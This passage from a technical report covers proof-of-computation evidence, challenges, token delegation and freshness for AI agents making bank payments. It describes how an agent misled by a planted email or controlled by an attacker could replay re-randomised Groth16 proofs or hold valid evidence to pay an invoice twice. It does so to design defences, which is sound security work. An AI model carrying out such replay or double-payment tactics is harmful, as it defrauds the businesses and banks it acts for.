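The bank can use the Merkle root and a few neighbouring hashes to check that an entry belongs to the log. For a log of 1,000 entries, it needs about 10 hashes. The token doesn't include the proofs because some take up 50 kilobytes.

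How much of this the service checks depends on the risk of the action:

| Risk level | Examples in the draft | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading data | None |
| Medium | Creating or updating records | None |
| High | Financial decisions | TEE quote |
| Critical | Regulatory and other high-stakes decisions | TEE quote and cryptographic proof |

The supplier payment is a financial decision, so the bank would check a quote before paying. This conflicts with other parts of the draft, which leave the check to auditors. Krishnan and colleagues intend the log mainly for auditors and accept eventual consistency, so a copy of the log may be out of date for a while. They also state that requests can continue when the log is unavailable, because the signed root is enough for a decision at that moment and auditors can check the individual proofs later.

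The root alone doesn't show that a proof is valid. It fixes which entries the issuer committed to, but those entries can include hashes of invalid proofs. A bank that compares roots can detect a lagging copy of the log, since the root of an incomplete log differs from the one in the token. But the bank then has to wait or refuse the payment. Krishnan and colleagues recommend that regulated services such as banks refuse, so an outage of the log would still stop payments. It would be simpler for the agent to send the entry and its neighbouring hashes with the payment. The bank could then check the quote against the root without contacting the log.

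At the critical level, the draft's hybrid mode provides the quote immediately and the cryptographic proof later, because the draft estimates that the proof takes minutes to hours to produce. A bank could hold the payment until the proof arrives, which might be tolerable for an overnight batch. If it pays immediately, the proof can only help with an investigation afterwards.

The sample token's issue time also cannot be right. It is 10 seconds earlier than that of a log entry from the same session, and 30 and 35 seconds earlier than those of other sample entries. A signed token cannot contain the hash of entries that did not exist when the server signed it. This is probably a slip in the example, because elsewhere the server recomputes the root whenever it exchanges one token for another. The agent therefore needs a new token after each model run the bank will rely on, and in hybrid mode it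 needs another when the cryptographic proof is ready. A bank should reject any token older than the evidence it refers to.

The draft's diagram marks deterministic filters, programs that always give the same output for the same input, as needing no proof. This leaves a gap for the supplier payment, because the invoice-matching program is one of these filters. An auditor with the invoices can run it again, but the bank doesn't have the invoices, so the check that matters most to the bank would give it no usable evidence.

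The other gap is in a sample policy that requires a TEE quote for transfers. The policy checks that every log entry has the right type. In the policy language that the sample appears to use, this condition is true of an empty log, so an agent that recorded no model runs would pass. A second sample policy, which requires an entry for each model output, would catch this. The bank has to use both policies and also verify the evidence, because the policies check only the labels.

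### A challenge after refusal

An agent needs to know what the bank's policy requires. Under the Model Context Protocol, the bank already names the missing scopes when it refuses a call, and a challenge extends this to missing evidence. *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from the vendor EMILIA Protocol, defines such a challenge. Version 07, dated August 2026, was the latest that searches found in October.

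The bank refuses the payment with an HTTP 403 error and attaches a record of what it still needs. The main fields are these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `action_digest` | Hash of the payment, which the bank computes from the request it would carry out |
| `policy_digest` | Hash of the bank's policy at the time of the challenge |
| `required_evidence` | List of the evidence that is still missing |
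| `max_age_sec` | Greatest age of one piece of evidence when the bank evaluates it |

The record also has a nonce, an expiry time and the address of a document that defines the encoding. Schrock requires the bank to compare that address along with the digest, because the same hash can mean different things under different encodings.

The agent has to satisfy every entry in `required_evidence`, but the bank may list several acceptable formats within an entry, and one of them is enough. A bank that accepts either a cryptographic proof or a TEE quote therefore has to define a single type of evidence, such as "program run", with two formats. If it lists them as separate entries, the agent needs both. Macaroons can express the choice directly. Robert Escriva explained in a 2017 mailing-list thread that different discharges can answer the same third-party caveat, and the agent needs only one of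 them.

Even after the agent satisfies the challenge, the bank decides whether to authorise the payment by evaluating the new request under its current policy, which may have changed. Each challenge allows one attempt, so an agent that sends a faulty proof has to start again with a new nonce. The challenge may also include links where the agent can obtain evidence. Schrock treats these links as untrusted, since a forged one could lead the company to upload its invoices to an attacker.

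The draft specifies refusals precisely but does not define the message in which the agent returns its evidence, leaving that to separate profiles. So two companies could both implement the draft and still be unable to complete a payment. The draft also doesn't define a type of evidence for a program's run, and its examples require a person's approval instead. Schrock's team has written a reference implementation and 114 small test scenarios, but Schrock acknowledges that neither amounts to an independent implementation or an audit.

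Rosomakho (2026), of the security vendor Zscaler, addresses a related problem in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, another individual draft. In its example, an agent tries to pay 5,000 pounds. The bank returns a signed description of the payment, valid for five minutes, and the agent passes it unchanged to the client software, so nobody relies on the agent's own account of the payment. The client sends the description to an authorization server, which asks the right person or department for approval and then issues a token for that one transaction. In the June 2026 version, this token is an ordinary access token that describes the approved operation.

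In Schrock's challenge, the bank receives the evidence and verifies it, while in Rosomakho's, the authorization server judges the evidence and the bank learns only that the server approved. Schrock explicitly rules out using one challenge in place of the other, so a valid answer to an evidence challenge does not supply a transaction-specific OAuth grant if the bank requires one.

### A check before the server issues the token

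An authorization server can also refuse to issue a token until it receives evidence. Coetzee (2026) describes a version of this in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, an individual draft whose version 03 dates from July 2026. The agent's software presents an attestation, here a signed statement from its hosting platform that identifies the program making the request. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the statement was meant for this server and has an expiry time, and puts a hash of the statement into the token. The token may not expire later than the attestation. The server may also set a maximum attestation age for a class of action, for example 300 seconds for payments.

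Coetzee's final token covers a single action and lasts only seconds. It contains an action digest, which the bank recomputes from the actual call. If the digest is missing, the bank must refuse the call. An agent misled by a planted email therefore cannot use a token for one payment to make another.

The attestation shows which program is asking, but not that the program ran the invoice check. Coetzee stresses that it proves identity, not entitlement. A server could apply the same procedure to evidence of a run by verifying it, putting its hash in the token and limiting the token's life accordingly. The bank would still depend on the server's judgement, because under the draft the server keeps the original attestation and passes on only the hash.

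Kahrer's OAuth client challenge draft (2026) adds an error code that lets the server request further input, such as an assertion or a credential, before it issues a token. Kahrer explained on the OAuth mailing list in May 2026 that the framework deliberately leaves open what the server requests. Evidence of a computation would fit, though someone would have to define it.

In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) go further by giving agents no standing permission. Several evaluators independently assess a "Justification Proof" for each high-stakes action, and only their approval produces a short-lived identity for carrying it out. The "proof" is a record of why the action is admissible, so the word has the same ambiguity as in Wang's work. The record would have to include evidence of the program's run to meet the bank's requirement.

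| Place | Who can set the requirement | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon caveat | The bank or any later holder | A discharge from the checking service |
| Policy and log | The bank | A root hash, and entries if the log is up to date |
| Challenge | The bank, for each request | The evidence itself |
| Issuance | The authorization server | A token with a hash of the evidence |

For the supplier payment, the bank would probably do best to keep the rule in its own policy and announce it in a challenge. The rule can then depend on the amount and payee, the bank can change it without waiting for old tokens to expire, and the agent cannot remove it. However, each payment requires one extra exchange. The company can still put a requirement in the token to restrain its own agent, and the bank then enforces both.

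### The supplier payment, checked in order

The two records below are illustrations with shortened hashes. The field `required_proofs` in the token is invented for this example.

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "accounts-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO..." },
  "required_proofs": {
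    "invoice-match": {
      "program": "sha256:77d0...",
      "result": "pass",
      "above_cents": 100000,
      "max_age_sec": 300
    }
  }
}
```

The token is valid from 10:00 to 10:10, and `cnf` ties it to the agent's key. For payments above 1,000 euros, the token requires a "pass" from the named program within the last 300 seconds. The token contains this requirement but not the evidence that it was met, so the server can issue the token before the program runs. This avoids the repeated reissuing in the design of Krishnan and colleagues.

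At 10:01 the agent sends the payment without evidence. The bank checks the token and the key, computes the action digest, finds that the amount is above its own limit, and refuses with this challenge, which uses Schrock's field names:

```
{
  "@version": "AE-CHALLENGE-v1",
  "challenge_id": "c-4471",
  "nonce": "q83vEjRWeJCrze8SNFZ4kA",
  "action_digest": "sha256:5e1c...",
  "action_profile": "https://bank.example/payment/v3",
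  "audience": "https://agent.company.example",
  "policy_id": "https://bank.example/policy/high-risk-v4",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:b90a...",
  "required_evidence": [
    {
      "requirement_id": "invoice-match",
      "type": "https://bank.example/evidence/program-run",
      "profiles": [
        "https://bank.example/format/zk-proof-v1",
        "https://bank.example/format/tee-quote-v1"
      ],
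      "proof_predicates": [
        "https://bank.example/predicate/invoice-match-v12-pass"
      ],
      "max_age_sec": 300
    }
  ],
  "present_as": ["https://bank.example/present/v1"],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:06:00Z"
}
```

The program and the result appear as a web address under `proof_predicates` because the draft allows extra fields inside an entry only if a profile defines them. The bank must not change what that address means while the challenge lasts. If it redefined "version 12", the company might prove something different from what the bank checked.

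The agent could have learned from its token which program the company needs to run, but it can get the nonce only from the bank. At 10:02 the company runs the program on the payment and produces evidence that contains the digest and the nonce. At 10:03 the agent sends the payment again, now with the evidence and a reference to the challenge. The bank proceeds in this order:

1. It reads the request within fixed size limits and rejects repeated field names.
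2. It checks the token and the agent's key, and confirms that this is the agent named in the challenge.
3. It retrieves the challenge it stored, computes the action digest afresh from the payment in this request, and compares the two digests.
4. It marks the nonce as used, provided that the challenge has not expired.
5. It verifies that the evidence is valid for version 12 of the program and that the statement contains this digest, this nonce and "pass".
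6. It confirms that the program ran within the last 300 seconds, and that the evidence meets every requirement in the challenge and in the token. Where the two differ, the stricter one applies.
7. It applies its current policy, which includes the sanctions list and the running total for this payee.
8. It records the payment as in progress, so that no other server can make it too.
9. It computes the digest once more, from the instruction it is about to send, and pays.

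Steps 1 to 7 broadly follow Schrock's order, with the ordinary token checks added. The quick comparisons come first so that a flood of malformed requests does not tie up the proof verifier. The bank uses up the nonce before it checks the evidence because two copies of the same request could otherwise reach two servers at once and both pass. A misled agent can therefore waste one challenge after another by sending bad proofs, so Schrock requires a limit on how many new challenges the bank issues automatically for the same payment.

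The last two steps come from the companion draft *The EMILIA Protocol* (2026), in which Schrock insists that software keep several results separate. Evidence is "verified" when the proof is valid, "matched" when it concerns this payment, and "satisfied" when all requirements are met. The payment is "authorised" only once the bank's policy permits it, and "consumed" once the bank has recorded that this permission has been used. A service that treats "verified" as "authorised" will pay on any valid proof. In *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), Schrock points out that several pieces of evidence can each pass their own check and still refer to different actions.

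The same order determines what the agent can do after a refusal:

| What happened | Step that fails | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the supplier's account number after the check | 3 | The agent requests a new challenge, and the company runs the program on the changed payment |
| The agent sent the request twice | 4 | The agent waits for the first result |
| The bank cannot reach its record of used nonces | 4 | The bank reports a temporary fault and does not pay |
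| The company ran version 11 of the rules | 5 | The company runs version 12 with a new nonce |
| The program returned "fail" | 5 | A person looks at the invoice |
| The supplier appeared on a sanctions list at 10:02 | 7 | The bank refuses, although the proof is valid |

If the payment network does not reply after step 9, the bank cannot tell whether the money has gone. It has to record the outcome as unknown and ask the network before trying again, because a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. The checks apply only to payments that pass through this enforcement point, so an older payment interface that accepts the same token without evidence would let a payment bypass all nine steps.

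### When one agent hands the payment to another

The accounts agent may pass the job to a payments agent and give it a token derived from its own. The requirement can be lost at this point without any attack, because the software that creates the new token may copy only the fields it recognises, such as the account and the amount limit, and leave out `required_proofs`. If the bank reads only the new token, it finds no requirement.

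Coetzee's draft prevents this with narrowing-only rules, under which a derived token can never permit more than its parent. The agent presents the whole chain of tokens, and each token contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can attach a token to a different parent. The bank combines the limits from every token. If the new token lacks a limit, the bank takes it from the nearest earlier token that has it, so the payments agent would still need the invoice check. A derived token also cannot expire later than its parent, and each transfer lowers the limit on further transfers by one.

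These rules need care with proof requirements, because the draft's rule for lists points the wrong way. A list in the derived token has to be a subset of the parent's list. That works for a list of permitted payees, where a shorter list permits less. A list of required proofs behaves in the opposite way:

```
Parent token:   "required_proofs": ["invoice-match", "payee-screen"]
Derived token:  "required_proofs": []
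```

The empty list is a subset of the parent's list, so it passes the test. Because the limit is present, the bank does not take it from the parent. When the bank intersects the two lists, no requirement remains. A developer who adds a list of proofs to the draft's scope field would create this error. Coetzee warns that the language for limits must be provably narrowing and recommends automated tests with random chains, which ought to catch the error.

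The illustrative token avoids the problem by giving each requirement a name and its own fields. Under Coetzee's rules, text fields must stay the same, so the derived token cannot substitute another program, and numbers may only decrease. Lowering `max_age_sec` requires fresher evidence, and lowering `above_cents` applies the requirement to more payments, so both changes make the token stricter. A field such as "minimum number of independent checks" would fail again, because lowering it from 2 to 1 makes the token weaker.

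Suresh and Gao define narrowing more tightly. The derived token keeps the same action `a` and resource `r`, its call budget `b` and expiry `e` may not increase, and the number of further transfers `d` must fall:

```
a' = a,   r' = r,   b' <= b,   e' <= e,   d' < d
```

This definition omits the prerequisites, which the policy engine checks for the requesting agent when it issues the original token. If the invoice check were a prerequisite, a second agent could act on a result that the first agent obtained earlier, possibly for another invoice. In their banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. This limits the damage but does not tie the invoice check to the payment.

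Macaroons are the simplest way to preserve the requirement when one agent passes a token to another. The payments agent can add caveats to the macaroon it receives, but it cannot remove the one that requires the invoice check, and the bank requires every caveat to hold. The bank doesn't need to compare lists of requirements or have a rule for which changes make a requirement stricter. Putting the requirement in the bank's own policy is safer still, because no agent ever holds a copy of it.

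A derived token can keep the requirement and still come with evidence about the wrong action. Suppose the accounts agent sends the instruction "settle invoice 1107", and the payments agent turns it into a transfer with an amount, a currency and an account number. Evidence about the instruction does not cover the transfer, because the payments agent could have filled in a different account. Schrock requires each service to compute its own digest from the action that reaches it, and notes that valid records from earlier steps do not prove that the actions were equivalent. The company therefore has to run the matching program on the final transfer that the payments agent writes.

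## Freshness

The bank's challenge requires a program run from the last 300 seconds, but an age limit is ambiguous until someone defines which event starts the clock. Schrock leaves this to the evidence format, which must define either an issue time or an observation time. The choice matters because the parts of a payment request can differ in age.

### Six things that can be out of date

| What can be stale | How it happens | What the bank can check |
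|---|---|---|
| Proof | The company made it last month, for the same rent to the same landlord | That the statement contains a nonce the bank has just issued |
| Input data | The program reads an invoice list from 9:00, and the company paid the invoice at 9:30 | A signed date on the data, or a confirmation from their source |
| Policy version | The company runs version 12 after the bank has moved to version 13 | The policy identifier, against the bank's current list |
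| Software measurement | A server still runs a release that the bank stopped accepting in August | The measurement, against the bank's current list |
| Revocation status | The company withdrew the agent's key two minutes ago | A recent signed report on the key's status |
| Token | The agent presents it at 10:11, and it expired at 10:10 | The expiry time |

A new proof can rely on old data. Suppose the company keeps reserves at a second bank, and its rules allow large payments only while that account holds at least 200,000 euros. The program reads the balance from a file that the accounting system wrote last night. If a tax payment emptied the account at 8:00, a proof made at 10:02 with today's nonce would still pass every check, but the program's result would be wrong. Cutting the proof's maximum age from 300 seconds to 30 wouldn't help, because the file would be just as old.

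Revocation also needs its own evidence. A challenge in Schrock's format can require the status "current", which requires a separately authenticated report no older than the bank allows. The bank may not treat a key as valid just because it is missing from an unsigned list of withdrawn keys, since anyone who can give the bank an old copy of such a list can hide a recent withdrawal.

### Three ways to date evidence

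The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes three methods of establishing freshness. It is about checking signed reports on a remote machine's software, but its treatment of time applies equally well to cryptographic proofs. It is an informational document, not a standard, and defines no message formats.

With timestamps, the prover writes the time into the evidence and signs it. The bank subtracts that time from its own and checks the difference against its limit. The bank needs no earlier message or stored data to work out the evidence's age. But the two clocks have to agree closely, and the bank has to trust the prover's clock. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock and can only read an outside one, which the TEE does not protect.

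With nonces, the prover has to include a value from the verifier in the evidence, so it must have completed the evidence after the verifier created the nonce. Their clocks do not need to agree. However, this method needs an extra round trip, and the verifier has to store each nonce for a while.

With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends everyone a new identifier at regular intervals, such as every 60 seconds. The prover includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier accepts any of the last few. If the bank accepts the current identifier and the four before it, the evidence can be up to 300 seconds old. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the bank stores five identifiers however many customers it has. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), an Internet-Draft from an IETF working group, proposes a similar way to establish freshness across a distributed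 system.

| Method | What the bank learns about time | State for dating | Extra round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time the prover wrote down | None | None |
| Nonce | The evidence is younger than the nonce | One record for each open nonce | One |
| Epoch identifier | The evidence is younger than the start of that epoch | A few recent identifiers | None, but regular broadcasts |

An attacker who can alter epoch identifiers can keep everyone in one epoch, so that old evidence still counts as fresh. Authenticating the messages prevents this, and numbering them reveals any that are lost or reordered, but an attacker can still delay them. If a bank receives each identifier two minutes late, it will accept evidence two minutes older than it intends. The bank can avoid this by distributing the identifiers itself. A delay will then only make the company's evidence look too old, and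 the bank will refuse a payment it could have made.

Timestamps and epoch identifiers also allow replay, because the same evidence stays acceptable until it expires. The bank would still need a record of used evidence. In the supplier payment, the bank already sends a challenge to tell the agent what is missing, so it includes the nonce in that message without adding a round trip.

Nonces and timestamps can be combined. If the company's clock is tamper-proof but runs fast or slow, one exchange with a nonce can measure its difference from the bank's clock. Timestamps are then enough for later payments, until the clocks drift apart again.

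### A time the prover chooses

In a zero-knowledge proof, the time `t` is a public number in the statement, and the circuit has no clock to check it against. A company can run the matching program at 8:00, set `t` to 10:02, and send the proof two hours later. A thief cannot change `t` once the proof is made, but the prover can choose any value beforehand. The bank employee who signed DPoP records in advance used the same trick.

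A nonce from the bank prevents the company from using a proof it completed before the bank issued the nonce. Schrock requires at least 16 random bytes, which gives 2^128 possible values, too many for anyone to guess one in advance. If the bank's clock reads 10:01:00 when it issues the nonce and 10:03:00 when the proof arrives, the company completed the proof within those 120 seconds. The IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a draft on requests for digital certificates, likewise requires the nonce to come from the relying party or the verifier.

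The nonce shows when the proof was made, but not when the data that went into it was collected. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that stores values when it starts up and signs them much later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. A server's software measurement can be old in the same way, even in a quote signed a second ago.

Because the matching program is deterministic, the time of the run hardly matters at all. The 9:00 invoice list produces the same "pass" whenever the company runs the program. The age of the list matters, and Birkholz and colleagues show how to bound it if the verifier trusts the prover to report an interval:

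```
(evidence received - nonce issued) + (evidence made - data read) < limit
```

The bank measures the first interval on its clock and the company measures the other on its own, so the two clocks need not agree. In the example, the evidence arrives 120 seconds after the nonce. If the company read its invoices 90 seconds before it finished the proof, they were at most 210 seconds old when the proof arrived, which is within the 300-second limit. A list from 9:00 would exceed the limit by about an hour, if the company reported its age honestly.

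To avoid relying on the company's report, the invoice database could sign the records together with the bank's nonce, and the circuit could check that signature. This would stop the prover from using an old list. It makes the circuit larger and requires the bank to trust the database's key. However, a misled agent usually has less control over the database than over the files it passes to a program.

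### The acceptance rule

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández keep freshness outside the circuit because it depends on records that change with every payment. Their gateway accepts a statement `x` with a proof under this rule, where `N` is the set of used nonces:

```
Accept(x, proof) = Verify(x, proof) AND Fresh(n, t, N)
Fresh(n, t, N)   = (n is not in N) AND (t_min <= t <= t_max)
```

After accepting the request, the gateway adds its nonce `n` to `N`. It rejects a replay because the nonce is already in `N`, and it rejects a proof whose time `t` is outside the bounds.

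The rule does not require that the gateway issued the nonce. A prover could therefore invent an unused nonce and a suitable time, and a proof from 8:00 would pass at 10:02. It could do so only once, so the rule does stop replay, but the proof's age would depend on the prover's honesty. A bank that wants to limit the age should accept a payment only if all four of these conditions hold:

```
Verify(x, proof) = 1
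the bank issued n for this action
n is not in N
now - time when the bank issued n <= 300 seconds
```

The value `t` is then free for another purpose, such as recording when the company read its data.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández bound an attacker's chance of a successful replay by the chance of forging a proof plus the chance that the gateway fails to maintain or enforce its record of nonces. The first is negligible for a sound proof system, so practically all of the risk comes from the second, which depends on ordinary database engineering.

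### What the replay store has to recognise

A replay store is the bank's record of evidence already used. With Groth16, saving a hash of every accepted proof and refusing any proof with the same hash does not prevent reuse, because anyone can turn a valid proof into a different valid proof of the same statement.

A Groth16 proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, `A`, `B` and `C`. The verifier combines points with an operation called a pairing, written `e`, and tests one equation:

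```
e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L(x), γ) · e(C, δ)
```

The Greek letters are fixed values from the verification key, and `L(x)` is a sum with a term for each public value in the statement. A pairing lets a factor move from one side to the other. Anyone can therefore pick a number `r` other than zero and compute:

```
A' = (1/r)·A      B' = r·B      C' = C
e(A', B') = e(A, B)
```

The new proof satisfies the same equation but has different bytes. Anyone who copies an accepted proof can make a new one without the invoices or the company's secret key. A misled agent, which holds the right token and signing key, could send the 48,000 euros twice, and a store of proof hashes would not match the second request to the first.

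Baghery, Kohlweiss and colleagues show in *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK* that an attacker can re-randomise a Groth16 proof but cannot turn it into a proof of another statement. The nonce is part of the statement, so a store keyed by nonce catches every re-randomised copy. *On the Malleability of Groth16 Proofs*, Sui's post for developers on its blockchain, likewise advises treating two proofs of one statement as the same spending action.

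This protection depends on technical conditions in the prover's software. According to Sui, the common libraries snarkjs and arkworks already meet them. The nonce needs particular care because the policy doesn't use it. If the nonce appears in none of the circuit's equations, its term in `L(x)` is zero and the proof verifies with any nonce. The bank can easily test for this by taking a valid proof, changing the nonce in the statement and confirming that verification fails.

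Schrock keys the store on the nonce and its issuer's authenticated identity. The action digest would be a poor key because next month's rent may have the same amount, payee and account as this month's, and the bank would refuse it as a replay. If the bank runs the same service under two web addresses, both must count as one issuer, or an agent could use the same nonce once at each address.

### Claiming a nonce once

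The bank claims the nonce before it checks the proof, so that two copies of a request cannot both pass. This works only if the store looks up the nonce and marks it as used in one indivisible step. In a typical database this is a single command:

```
UPDATE challenges SET state = 'claimed'
WHERE issuer = :issuer AND nonce = :nonce
  AND body_hash = :body_hash
  AND state = 'open' AND expires_at > now();
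```

If the command changes one row, this server has claimed the nonce and then checks the proof. If it changes none, the server refuses the request. The expiry test belongs in the same command, since a challenge could otherwise expire between the test and the claim. Schrock also requires the store to reserve space at this point for any follow-up challenge, so that a full store cannot leave a request half processed.

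All of the bank's servers have to use one authoritative store, or divide the nonces among several stores so that each nonce belongs to exactly one. With 16 stores, the first four bits of the nonce could determine which one holds it. The agent cannot influence the choice of store, because the bank chose the nonce. Copies that take a few seconds to synchronise are not enough, because an agent could use the same nonce at two of them in the meantime.

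If a server cannot reach the owner, it must report a temporary fault. It must not report a replay, because it cannot check whether anyone has used the nonce, and it must not start its own list.

The store can be small. At 50 challenges a second, each lasting 300 seconds, it holds about 15,000 live records, or 7.5 megabytes at 500 bytes each. A flood of requests could still fill it, so Schrock requires a fixed upper limit and forbids the bank from making room by deleting a used nonce that is still live. The bank must keep each record until the challenge has expired and any check in progress has finished. It can save space by signing the whole challenge instead of storing it, and creating a record only when an answer arrives.

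That saving makes losing the store more dangerous. If the bank stores every challenge it issues and loses the store, it refuses all open challenges because it no longer recognises them, and agents only have to ask again. If it signs challenges and stores only the used nonces, an empty store makes every used nonce look new, so a replay succeeds. Restoring a backup causes the same problem in either design, because the backup doesn't record nonces used after it was made. The simplest remedy is to refuse every challenge issued before the restart. With a 300-second life, they would all have expired within five minutes anyway.

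The store's clock should also decide whether a challenge has expired, because the bank's servers may differ by several seconds and the agent's own timestamp is useless here. Under Schrock's draft, the bank may also measure the age of the evidence at the time of the claim. This is convenient, but it leaves out the time the bank spends on verification and any wait before it pays. If the evidence passes at 299 seconds and the payment then waits a minute for the payment network, the evidence is 359 seconds old when the money moves. Birkholz and colleagues place the decisive comparison at the operation itself, so the bank should compare the times again just before it pays.

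### The time budget

Everything between the starting event and the payment uses up part of the window `W`:

```
queueing + proving + transfer + verification + delay to execution <= W
```

If the bank counts from the moment it issued the nonce, transfer includes the delivery of the challenge. The times below are assumptions that fit the supplier payment, for a company with one machine that makes proofs:

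| Step | Seconds | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Bank issues the nonce | | 10:01:00 |
| Challenge reaches the company | 5 | 10:01:05 |
| Payment waits behind one other | 55 | 10:02:00 |
| Company runs the program and makes the proof | 55 | 10:02:55 |
| Proof reaches the bank | 5 | 10:03:00 |
| Bank verifies the proof | 1 | 10:03:01 |
| Bank applies its policy and pays | 9 | 10:03:10 |
| Total | 130 | |

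This leaves 170 of the 300 seconds. Most of the time used is spent generating proofs or waiting in the queue that proving creates. The small circuit of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández takes about a third of a second to prove, so using it would eliminate the queue. A proof about a large model that takes an hour cannot fit in the window.

If the agent requests challenges for several payments at once, the payment in position `k` in the queue takes 20 + 55`k` seconds. The fifth takes 295 seconds and just meets the deadline, while the sixth takes 350 and misses it. In a batch of twelve, the company would compute seven valid proofs that arrive too late to use. If the agent then retried all seven payments at once, the queue would form again. Schrock's challenge can include an earliest time for the next attempt and a random extra delay to spread out retries.

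A better remedy is for the agent to request each challenge only when the machine is about to become free. The bank then measures about 75 seconds for every payment, however long the batch, because the payments do their waiting before the clock starts. A batch of twelve takes about eleven minutes in total, so the example's token would expire at 10:10, before the last payments reached the bank, and the agent would need a new one.

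With timestamps, the bank also has to allow for error in the clocks. Suppose the company's clock and the bank's may differ by up to 5 seconds. The age that the bank calculates may then be 5 seconds too high or too low:

```
No refusal of an honest prover:   true age + 5 <= limit
Oldest evidence that can pass:    limit + 5
```

If the company's and the bank's clocks can differ by 5 seconds, a limit of 300 seconds means that an honest company has to finish within 295 to be sure of acceptance, and that the bank may accept evidence that is 305 seconds old. To ensure that evidence is at most 300 seconds old, the bank has to set the limit to 295, which leaves the company 290. Using clocks lets the count start when the program reads its data at 10:02:00 rather than when the bank issues the nonce. The payment then uses only 70 seconds of the limit, plus 5 for the clock difference, but the bank has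 to trust the company about when it read the data.

### Short and long windows

With a longer window, the bank refuses fewer honest companies whose machines are busy, but the facts have more time to change. Suppose that 10,000 payments take the following times by the bank's count: 6,000 take 75 seconds, 2,500 take 130, 1,000 take 185, 400 take 240, 90 take 295 and 10 take 350. Suppose also that in any hour, 20 of every 10,000 invoices change in a way that matters, for instance because the company pays them by another route. These figures are again invented.

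| Window | Honest payments refused, of 10,000 | Invoices that change within the full window, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 4,000 | 0.7 |
| 200 seconds | 500 | 1.1 |
| 300 seconds | 10 | 1.7 |
| 600 seconds | 0 | 3.3 |

The last column overstates the danger from honest companies. Their payments take 109 seconds on average, and a longer window would not slow them down. A longer window mainly helps a prover who waits on purpose. An agent under an attacker's control could obtain a valid proof, hold it until the company has paid the invoice through another channel, and then collect a second payment. Going from 300 to 600 seconds would save 10 honest payments in 10,000 but double the time available for this attack. On these figures, 300 seconds is a sensible choice, though a company with slower proofs would need more machines or a longer window.

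No window closes the gap completely, because an invoice can change in the second after the program reads it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make the same point about their own relation, noting that the proof fixes the context at the time of the check but does not prevent that context from changing before the payment. The bank has to look at the facts again to catch such a change.

### Tying a token to the data behind a decision

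The token in *Insuring Every Action*, which stops working if the data behind the decision change, takes this approach. The software that issues it also sets aside part of a risk budget for each action by an agent. There are three steps:

1. Quote: the software reads the relevant data, evaluates the proposed action and calculates how much of the budget to set aside. Nothing changes in the outside world.
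2. Bind: it reserves that amount and issues the signed token, which also has an expiry time. The reservation is indivisible, so two agents cannot spend the same budget.
3. Commit: the component that carries out the action compares the hashes and the policy version in the token with the current ones. If the data have changed, it cancels the token. The software then either evaluates the action again or takes a safer step, which for a large payment means preparing a draft for a person to approve.

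A time limit treats all evidence of the same age alike. The hash cancels even a two-second-old token if somebody has just changed the supplier's account number. It would also let the bank use a longer window, because old evidence does less harm when the data behind it have not changed.

Identical data must produce identical hashes, so the design fixes the order of tables, rows and columns, rounds decimal numbers to six places and writes timestamps in UTC to the millisecond. The paper is less clear about how much data the hash should cover. The token's field is called `world_readset_hash`, which suggests only the data that the decision used. Elsewhere the paper puts a hash of the whole state into the token, including the audit log and the list of outstanding tokens. Taken literally, that would cancel every token as soon as the software issued another one, so a busy bank has to use the narrower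 version.

Even the narrow version can refuse actions that should go ahead. If the hash covers the exact balance of the account, a 12-euro card purchase cancels a payment that the account could easily cover. Checking the condition again ("the balance is at least 48,000 euros") is better than requiring the same balance. The design's budget allows some tolerance of this kind, because each token specifies the largest amount that the software may set aside for the action and fails if the action would now need more.

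The component that pays must also be able to read the data. The bank can read the balance, the running total for the payee and the sanctions list, but not the company's invoices. For those, the statement could include a hash of the records that the program read. Just before paying, the bank would query the company's database to check that the hash is still current, and require a signed response. This adds one round trip. If the response takes a second, the unprotected interval for the invoices shrinks from more than a minute to about a second, as long as the response is accurate.

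For data on the bank's side, the bank should compare the hashes and make the payment in one database transaction. If these are separate steps, another payment can empty the account between them.

Evidence that the check works in practice is thin. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a database in 150 runs, and the software prevented the expected losses whenever the budget was too small for the harmful action. The results cover losses, repeated proposals, referrals to a person and use of the budget, but not how often the software cancelled a token because the data had changed, or how many of those cancellations were unnecessary.

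## Cryptographic proofs of computation

The time budget for the supplier payment included an assumed 55 seconds for the company to run its matching program and prove the result, but the actual time depends on the program. With the proof systems of late 2026, proving a small policy check takes from under a second to several seconds, and proving a run of a large language model takes from about one minute to several minutes. The bank can check such a proof without seeing the invoices, using special hardware or trusting the company's machines, but it still has to trust the mathematics and the code behind the proof.

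### From a program to constraints

A proof system works on equations, so the company must first rewrite its program as constraints over a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to `p` − 1 for some prime `p`, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at `p`.

Suppose the matching program has only two rules. The payment `a` must equal the private invoice total `v`, and it may not exceed 50,000 euros. The first rule is a single equation. The second is harder because a finite field has no natural "less than". The usual solution is to show that the difference between the limit and the payment fits into a fixed number of bits:

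```
a - v = 0
b_i * (b_i - 1) = 0        for i = 0, 1, ..., 15
50000 - a = b_0 + 2*b_1 + 4*b_2 + ... + 32768*b_15
```

The middle line forces each `b_i` to be 0 or 1. For a payment of 48,000 euros the difference is 2,000, and suitable bits exist. For 60,000 euros the difference is −10,000, which the field represents as `p` − 10,000. In a large field this number doesn't fit into 16 bits, so no choice of bits satisfies all 18 constraints.

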